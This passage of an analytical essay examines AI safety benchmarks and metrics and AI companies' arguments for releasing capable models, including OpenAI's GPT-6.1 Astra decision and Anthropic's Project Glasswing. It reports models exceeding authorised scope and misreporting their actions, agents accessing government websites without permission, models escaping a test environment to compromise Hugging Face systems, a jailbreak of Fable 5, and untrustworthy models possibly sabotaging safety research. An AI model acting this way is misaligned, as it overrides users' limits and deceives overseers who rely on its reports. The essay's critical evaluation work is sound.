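Here c is the model's stated confidence, and a is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, whether or not its stated confidence is well calibrated.

Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A second model always states 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Its confidence is 15 percentage points too low, but it has a much better (lower) Brier score of 0.0225 + 0.0475, or 0.07. A company that compared the two by Brier score would wrongly conclude that the second model is better calibrated, when it is only more accurate.

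The *root mean square calibration error* avoids this by taking the square root of the first part alone. It gives the first model 0 and the second 0.15. Among the chat models, Brier scores correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while calibration error correlated only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same contrast in image-recognition models, at 98.5% and 15.2%. Measured by calibration error, chat models were also worse calibrated on average than the base models developers make them from.

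The Brier score works reasonably well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, since accuracy then stays about the same. The researchers doubt that people will keep to that restriction once a measure becomes popular, because companies will want to use it to compare models. The narrower measure can also mislead. A useless model that guesses at random among four answers and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

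### What the correlations leave open

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A patient is better off with a model that doesn't repeat medical myths, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues conclude that if larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain. That seems a sensible way to divide a research budget, but it would be a poor reason to stop testing, since the next model could break the trend.

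A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities may also miss the part of a property that matters most. TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the truth from one that knows it and states something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two by first asking each model neutral questions to establish what it consistently treated as true. They then pressured it to state the opposite, for example in a press statement for someone with a reason to mislead, and counted a lie when it contradicted its neutral answer. Across 27 models, the correlation with training computation was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

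The companies behind these models trained them differently, and the researchers think that higher honesty scores probably reflect those choices, so the negative figure doesn't show that scale makes models lie. But it is a reason for companies not to cite factual accuracy as evidence of honesty.

A low correlation with capabilities is little evidence that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero. Evaluators also need evidence that the test is related to the harm, and that evidence is often missing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends using measurement theory to connect what they measure to the world outside the test.

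The hardest problem is that more capable models tend to be newer, and developers have usually given newer models more safety training. A high correlation between safety scores and capability might therefore reflect years of safety work rather than capability itself. shash42 raised this objection in a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, and added that the correlations could change direction. For instance, if companies started removing dangerous biology knowledge from their best models, those models would score better on the biosecurity test, and its correlation with capability would become positive. A benchmark's designers could also lower its correlation by selecting models that give a lower result.

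In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and may not persist. He suggested comparing models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even models from one family. The 2024 study partly does this, since eight of its 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. But that also means it provides less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. If every model scores between 90 and 92 on a safety test, the ranking might match capability perfectly, but a much more capable model would gain only two points. A safety method that added five points would stand out. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, suggested reporting both the correlation and how much scores vary between models, and adamk broadly agreed.

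### Two audits from 2026

More recent studies have tested more models and found other ways that safety scores can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The audit used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its headline measure is F1, which combines two quantities. *Recall* is the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and *precision* is the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct:

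F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of records that are unsafe, which makes its F1 score 2p / (1 + p). On R-Judge p is 0.527, so the program scores 1.054 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave valid answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

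The program's F1 score depends entirely on the mix of records. It would score 0.95 if 90% of them were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. A better measure for this purpose is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsafe records a model catches and the share of harmless ones it clears. The program gets 0.5 on this measure, the same as a coin toss. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records and had a balanced accuracy of 0.76, but its F1 was 0.702, barely above the program's.

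The correlation with capability also depended on the measure. Balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records cleared correlated at only 0.16. The same benchmark can therefore look like a test of capability or not, depending on which score the developer reports.

An apparent trade-off early in the study did not hold up when the researchers included more models. Among the first seven, models that were better at clearing harmless records seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation for all 18 was also unstable, since removing one developer's models could move it to −0.22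 or 0.39.

Capability correlations can also be unreliable when few models are tested. The correlation between MMLU and clearing harmless records was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, but fell to 0.16 when they tested more. Ren and colleagues sensibly recommend that every new safety benchmark report its capability correlation, but a figure from nine models could easily be due to chance.

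A weak model can also look safe because it fails. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts in the model's favour. The safest of the 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that labelled only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge as safe. It may have refused most of the harmful tasks or failed at them, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Making such a model more competent could worsen its AgentHarm score even if it refused harmful tasks just as often.

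Still, capability explains only part of the variation in safety scores. On a larger set of up to 41 models, Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in how well they resisted attacks on their safeguards and whether they would blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Much of the difference was associated with which company made the model. This is consistent with companies' choices affecting safety, but the study included only a few models from each company and can't show which choices mattered. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone models are to dangerous behaviour when acting as agents, similarly found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a popular rating of general ability.

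In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. After setting aside eight benchmarks that had reliability problems or barely separated the models, they checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models in the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't, particularly those for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content.

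BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, was among the more troubling cases. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score was more closely correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average absolute correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

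Part of that gap may come from the other bias benchmarks, which agree poorly among themselves. Bias may also be several different things, in which case we should expect weak agreement. The researchers accept this, and note that they didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks. Their finding therefore doesn't prove that BBQ measures reasoning, but it is a good reason to test further before accepting a higher BBQ score as evidence of less bias.

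Benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as an AI judge or multiple choice, also tended to rank models alike, even when they were supposed to measure different things. In a statistical model that included both shared format and shared subject, format predicted agreement about twice as strongly. A company that reports three safety benchmarks scored by the same AI judge may therefore have less independent evidence than it seems.

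### What a developer should report

Companies often compare a new model's safety with that of their earlier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 on its own tests of behaviour and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Such comparisons help customers choose between models, but they can't show whether a particular safety method worked, because a new model usually also differs from the old one in size, data and training.

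To isolate the method's effect, the developer should compare the same model with and without it, just as the two-by-two design compares a van with and without the pace score. The figures below are invented, and each test is scored from 0 to 100.

| | Old model | New model without the safety method | New model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test (higher is safer) | 70 | 83 | 85 |
| Weapons knowledge (higher is more dangerous) | 40 | 60 | 58 |
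| General capability | 50 | 70 | 70 |

A company that published only the first and last columns of the safety row could announce a 15-point improvement. The middle column shows that 13 of those points came with the new model and the method added two. General capability didn't change between the second and third columns, so those two points count as differential safety progress, though a small amount.

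In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from ordinary data and the other from data without documents that a filter had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They kept the number of training examples equal.

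On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, coding, prose, mathematics, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly at the chosen filter setting.

The original model scored close to chance, so the result may not carry over to a much more capable one. But the experiment supports a modest claim about the filter that a comparison with last year's model could not. It also shows why developers should test the finished model, not only the safety component. One classifier the team considered for the filter was the best at sorting AI-written sample documents, but when the team added it as a second stage, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained with no filter.

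Training a leading model twice would be far too expensive, but developers can run the comparison on smaller models, as Chen and colleagues did. Many safety methods don't require a second training run. In the MASK study, Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, which raised one small model's honesty score by 12.2% but left plenty of room for improvement.

Future models might have something like the van camera's off switch. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experiment with the company AE Studio in which models stored what they learned about subjects such as virology and cybersecurity in separate modules. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on that knowledge, and it didn't reduce general performance. The largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text rather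 than what it could do. They warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Developers should report capability alongside safety, even when they don't expect capability to change. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models further on harmless tasks and compared them with the unmodified versions. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began answering everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous advice. An automated judge rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so the models' lost ability to answer properly looked like a loss of safety.

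A model can also earn a high safety score by refusing too much, just as a program can do well on R-Judge by calling everything unsafe. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The developer should therefore publish the refusal rates for both kinds of request, so that a customer can see whether the model has become better at telling them apart or just refuses more often.

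The report should also make clear what the developer tested. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect scores because filters blocked the test prompts before they reached the models. A filter is a legitimate safety function, and it protects customers whose service includes it. But the perfect scores don't measure how either model would respond to a harmful request that got past the filter.

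Finally, the developer should report changes in dangerous capability, even if every test of the model's behaviour improves. A better-behaved model can still do more damage when it misbehaves or someone misuses it. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model at the time, meaning that its behaviour best matched the company's intentions. Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. One reason, Anthropic explained in its risk report, was that greater skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made the model better at working around restrictions.

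In the hypothetical table, the safety method lowers the weapons-knowledge score by two points, but the new model still scores 18 points higher than the old one. An evaluator needs the first figure to judge whether the method works, and both figures to decide whether the company should release the model.

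## Why AI companies present capability releases as safety measures

Even when a new AI model could do more damage than the last one, its developer may argue that people are safer with it than without it. A *capability release* makes a more able model available, to selected users or to everyone. Leading AI companies have defended such releases with four main arguments:

- Safety research needs the most capable models.
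- Gradual release reveals faults and gives society time to adapt.
- If careful developers hold back, less careful ones will lead.
- Capable models can do safety work themselves.

(Anthropic's Project Glasswing rests on a more specialised argument, that defenders should get a powerful model before attackers do.)

A company builds a model, uses it internally, gives it to selected users and finally offers it to everyone. Each step exposes more people to the model's faults and to misuse, so a good argument for one step may not justify the next.

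### Research on the most capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the first argument at length. The company expects some of the most serious problems to arise only in models close to human ability, so researchers cannot study them on weaker ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In debate, for example, models argue opposing sides to help a person judge better. Researchers need to see how such methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can supply convincing evidence. Anthropic concludes that some organisation has to work with leading models and put safety first.

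The company admits that this is a difficult trade-off. Research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the leading ones.

In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay leaves out incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees will all face enormous pressure to move faster, and that a company that expects to resist this pressure should explain how. He also asks why other labs would heed the safety research Anthropic publishes. If they ignored it, the company would have done little more than add a competitor to the race.

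As a partial reply, Anthropic wrote in its essay that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Such commitments can restrain a company under commercial pressure if it can't easily rewrite them.

Whether safety research needs the largest models depends on the problem. Anthropic planned to study deception by training it into models too weak to be dangerous, and its later experiment on filtering out weapons data also used small models. But more capable models did worse on the sycophancy tests that Ren and colleagues examined, so some faults grow with ability. A company that relies on this argument should be able to name the studies it could not have done on a smaller model.

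Even then, the argument justifies only building the model and letting researchers use it, including researchers outside the company. Anthropic initially kept to this limit when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The narrower gap is a reason to think the release would do little extra harm, but it doesn't show that the safety research required having customers.

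Anthropic links research to deployment by saying that an organisation must also learn to build the latest safety findings into real systems quickly. This argument supports having some users, though probably not millions.

Revenue is a stronger link between capability releases and safety. If a company can train leading models only with money from sales, then its customers fund its safety research. The company could support this claim by disclosing what other funding it sought and how much of its income goes to safety research.

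Unlike most commercial arguments, this one includes a condition for stopping. Anthropic describes a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and companies must not develop very advanced systems. Anthropic's job would then be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. The company says it should assume this scenario is possible until it has sufficient evidence against it, and warns that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. It is therefore important to decide in advance what evidence would be enough. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that insiders were divided. Some believed researchers could solve how to control the most advanced models, while others thought companies should stop training new ones.

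### Gradual release

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company changed its approach. It used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive as a sudden leap, so it treated existing systems more cautiously than their power seemed to warrant. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, which OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*.

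The argument depends on several premises. Progress has to be gradual enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next. Real use has to reveal faults that tests miss, and the company has to correct them before the next model is much more powerful. Society also has to use the time to adapt. OpenAI itself qualifies the first premise, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

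Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, objected in March 2025 that this approach puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Fortune (2025) summarises his criticism as being that the approach tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Evidence that strong may not exist until after a model has caused harm.

OpenAI can reply that it considers alternatives to general release. In its post, it says that if risks become unacceptable, it may test models in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also puts the burden on the company in some cases. OpenAI may not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical"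 level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Brundage's objection is therefore stronger against the post than against the framework.

Iterative deployment can expose a model's faults and help society adapt to it. Adaptation is the better reason for general release, because a company can find many faults without selling the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. Schools, banks and courts, however, can hardly adjust to a technology they have never seen, and a private trial with a few partners won't prepare them.

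But adaptation also depends on the pace of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A software company might adjust its security within a month, but a legislature or an exam board usually can't. Twelve small releases in a year give people earlier warning than one large release, but if the total change is the same, they still have only a year to adjust to it.

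### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. It had intended the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the scope a user had authorised and one of reporting what it had done during a task. Jain explained that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Associated Press, carried as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

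The AP wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model's release, but CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company had chosen not to release it. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). To judge what the delay achieved, an evaluator would want all three versions' scores on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on.

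The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI. The company gave up a product that it expected to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. It could more easily have released the model and described the faults as something to learn from. The episode also weakens the claim that a company must release a model to the public to find its faults, because OpenAI found these before any customer used the model.

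However, safety and commercial interest largely favored the same decision. A coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a bad product, and customers would have complained. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over safety.

OpenAI's treatment of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is a harder test because the model mainly endangered people who were not OpenAI's customers. In August, the company slowed the model's release because it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person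 guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

A critic could conclude that OpenAI sells dangerous models as long as they obey the customer. OpenAI could answer that its safeguards reduced the risk of misuse enough, while it had no ready fix for GPT-6.1's behaviour. Both accounts fit the dates. Independent tests of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra would help decide between them, and the decision about GPT-6.1 can't replace those tests.

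### Keeping careful developers in the lead

Anthropic warned in a 2023 essay that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems. In its post on safety, OpenAI warns that authoritarian governments might overtake democratic ones by using AGI more effectively. These fears support a third argument for capability releases, which is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better if the most careful developers do it first.

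A careful company can improve safety by leading the AI race only if its rivals are likely to keep going regardless of what it does, and if being ahead gives it some influence over safety. It must also stay careful while racing, and must not speed up the race so much that the harm outweighs the benefit of its influence.

Any developer can justify a release by arguing that its competitors are less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI can each say this about the other, and both can say it about China. Several companies may sincerely believe they are the most careful, but most of them must be wrong. The argument could still be true for one company, but that company would have to show it with evidence about its safeguards and incidents, because every developer claims to have good intentions.

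OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan says that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt. If so, a company that holds back gives the world little extra time, but a company that leads doesn't stay ahead for long either, and its own techniques are among those that spread.

This argument supports building the model more directly than it supports selling it, since a company could stay ahead in research with a model it used only internally. Sales can bring money and influence over industry practice. They can also reduce harm directly if customers switch from a rival's less safe product. That benefit is largest when the rival's model is about equally capable, because the customers then get a safer version of something already available. Releasing a model that surpasses every rival's also gives customers capabilities they could not buy before.

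A developer that believes this argument should welcome a joint slowdown, because it could then be cautious without falling behind. The companies have called for one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in asking for a slower pace, and warned that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes collective action by the leading labs, together with government measures to change their incentives and monitor them. It says that concrete proposals on pacing will follow. Such a call commits a company to very little until the company supports specific rules that would bind it.

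Whether companies could keep to a joint slowdown depends partly on whether each prefers it to racing alone. Suppose each of two developers values slowing down alone at 0, both racing at 1 and both slowing down at 3. If racing alone is worth 4, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 unless someone can enforce an agreement. If racing alone is worth only 2, because even the winner fears what it has built, each will slow down once it can verify that the other has. A company that races only to keep careless rivals from leading should prefer a joint slowdown to racing alone.

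In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work, days after Anthropic had said that a pause on its own most capable models was unnecessary if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this reversed their usual roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more publicly cautious. The reversal doesn't show that Anthropic's concern about racing was insincere, because its stated reason for continuing was that its safeguards worked, and one rival's pause still left others. But Anthropic could no longer justify continuing by pointing to OpenAI's haste, so its case depended on the quality of the report, which outsiders can examine.

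OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents a company from waiting. They are weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which might well make a company lose its lead.

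### Keeping a model inside the company

A company can keep a model for internal use if selling it looks too dangerous. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated doing this with future models, according to Mills. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

In two recent incidents, AI models caused harm before any release, which supports the spokesperson's point. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other systems after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection during testing.

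Internal use of a model carries some risk, and general release adds the risks of misuse and of mistakes in many more places. An evaluator should examine that added risk rather than infer that the company may as well sell the model. Anthropic didn't make that inference. Its spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited delays to the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

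A better reason to worry about keeping models internal is that a company with sole access to the most capable AI gains power over its competitors, and perhaps over governments, while outside researchers can't check what the model does. Giving selected researchers and public bodies access would address much of this concern without putting the model on general sale.

### Models that do safety research

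The fourth argument is that capable models can help make AI safe. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that people could not supervise advanced systems without help from AI. OpenAI says it seeks safety methods that improve as models become more capable, and believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It acknowledges that this is "not yet proven".

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) reports that AI agents working as safety researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

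This substantial result gives the fourth argument some evidence. Each agent could check whether it was succeeding because people had already defined the failure and a way to measure it. Researchers working on the most capable models often lack such a measure. For example, a model that hides its reasoning may pass the tests meant to detect deception.

Research also requires judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and models have been much weaker at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so even the best score isn't far above chance.

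Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, a score slightly under half may be bad luck, and the experts' labels are also imperfect, since human judges disagree with them on nearly a quarter of the pairs. But the results provide no evidence that general progress had improved this kind of judgement.

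For now, models can multiply the amount of work done on problems that people have already defined well. This is valuable because measurable failures such as sycophancy affect many users. But if models also produce many more proposals on other problems, human reviewers will have to sort them.

A more troubling objection is that the model doing the safety research may be untrustworthy. One researcher told Mills that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a model could sabotage the research. Defenders can reply that people don't have to trust the model where they can check its results, and that a weaker but better-understood model can monitor a stronger one. Both replies work best for the measurable problems agents have already succeeded on.

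The argument mainly supports internal use, though it also supports giving outside safety researchers access, perhaps at a reduced price. Selling the same model to write advertisements advances safety research only by funding it. The argument also doesn't automatically support building the next model. If present models can already reduce well-defined failures, a company could use more of them for that work before training a stronger one. To justify the stronger model this way, the company should name the safety tasks that current models can't do and explain why it expects the new one to do them.

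The same agents can also speed up research on capabilities. If a company gives 5% of its automated research to safety and 95% to making models more powerful, a better research model could widen the gap between safety and capabilities. Publishing this split would let outsiders see which kind of research benefits most.

### What the companies call safety

Critics also argue that companies use the word "safety" in a way that favours them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI's language changed between December 2015 and July 2025. It reports that only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, the articles used "safe" and its variants 687 times, and "ethics" and its variants seven times. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used an ethics word in the text.

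The researchers' word counts don't establish their conclusion that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting limits on conduct. OpenAI rarely mentions ethics, which makes it an odd example of ethics-washing, and counting words can't show what a company did. Raw totals also rise when a company publishes more, and the same word can mean different things. OpenAI used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly in the reinforcement learning sense of a rule by which a program chooses its actions.

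Wilfley and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that a focus on safety prioritizes technical risk and compliance and sidelines justice and effects on society. A company that justifies a release this way may carefully weigh the chance of a catastrophe and never mention people who lose their jobs. Those losses belong among the harms of the whole bundle, even if nobody would call them a safety failure.

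*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) criticises AI companies' safety frameworks. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's values. The companies' frameworks instead mostly check whether a model stays within limits its developer set. Singhal considers this closer to security, in which an owner writes a policy and enforces it. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its developer trained good judgement into the model, though much of the risk comes from how people deploy and use it.

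Singhal considers the objection that these frameworks already assess risks in deployment and make particular people responsible, and grants that starting from a model's capabilities is reasonable. But the developer chooses which kinds of risk to assess, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. For example, OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back because it didn't meet "the bar", which OpenAI itself had set.

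The criticism is about who may accept the remaining risk. A customer can accept a faulty assistant for itself, but neither the customer nor OpenAI can accept the risk of a cyberattack on behalf of a hospital that uses neither company's products. This doesn't show that the bar was too low. Singhal leaves open how well such safeguards work, and a limit that a company sets for itself can still protect the public.

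### Conduct that would show sincerity

Sincere and convenient versions of the four arguments can use identical words. They should lead to different conduct, particularly when safety and profit conflict.

| Argument | If the company means it | If the argument is only convenient |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs leading models | It makes a separate case before selling a research model | It sells each model as soon as it is ready |
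| Gradual release is safer | It fixes known faults before widening access | It widens access on a commercial schedule |
| Careful developers should lead | It slows down when rivals verifiably do | It finds another rival to cite |
| Models can do safety work | It gives safety a large, published share of their work | It uses them mostly to build stronger models |

No single action shows whether a company means what it says, since even a sincere company will sometimes have good reasons to continue. The most informative cases are those where the safe choice was expensive and customers wouldn't have noticed the risky one. OpenAI's paused training runs come close. So does its monitoring of models in development, which increases computing needs for that work by 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic's delay in training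 a recent model is similar, but the company has the records that would show how long the delay lasted and what it cost.

Departures of safety staff are harder to interpret. Axios lists several senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. They may have lost confidence in the company, or they may have had better offers. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, the pause helped OpenAI keep valuable employees, so the company also had a commercial reason to pause.

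An evaluator can learn more from changes to the rules, especially when a company makes them just after its models reach a limit. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a sensible reason to revise a policy, but an evaluator should still check whether the new version allows anything the old one prohibited.

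OpenAI has also given outsiders a standard to hold it to. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it announced the GPT-6.1 decision, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI resumes its largest run, an evaluator can ask when it completed the documentation, who reviewed it and whether the reviewers could have stopped the run. Under the existing framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders may reject, with oversight from a board committee. Giving an outside reviewer the power to block a run would be a stronger sign of sincerity, because OpenAI's leaders could no longer overrule the safety case when following it became expensive.

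## Project Glasswing: a powerful model released for cyber defence

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The company withheld it from the public and, under the name Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

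Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a general-purpose model whose skill at security comes from a broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The safety rationale therefore concerns how Anthropic released the model rather than why it trained the model.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At the output price, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because participants spend them on Anthropic's own product at a price it sets.

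Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners with a use for the model, but they also had a commercial interest in it because they sold access through their cloud services. Their praise could still be accurate, but an evaluator should give more weight to repairs that outsiders can check.

### The route to general release

Anthropic said it would release models of this class to everyone once it had much stronger safeguards. According to its progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards that could reliably prevent serious misuse. Anthropic repeated this on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Many of the new participants ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems.

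A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. Trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. On 12 June, the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model. Anthropic could not separate its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The company then worked with the government on a system to detect and block jailbreaks. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

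Anthropic may have finished its safeguards in the week before the launch, but an evaluator should ask what tests the safeguards had passed. The suspension also shows a drawback of running a safety function and a commercial product on closely related models. The reported problem was in the public version, but defenders lost access to Mythos 5 as well.

In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). In October it merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access, which Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes:

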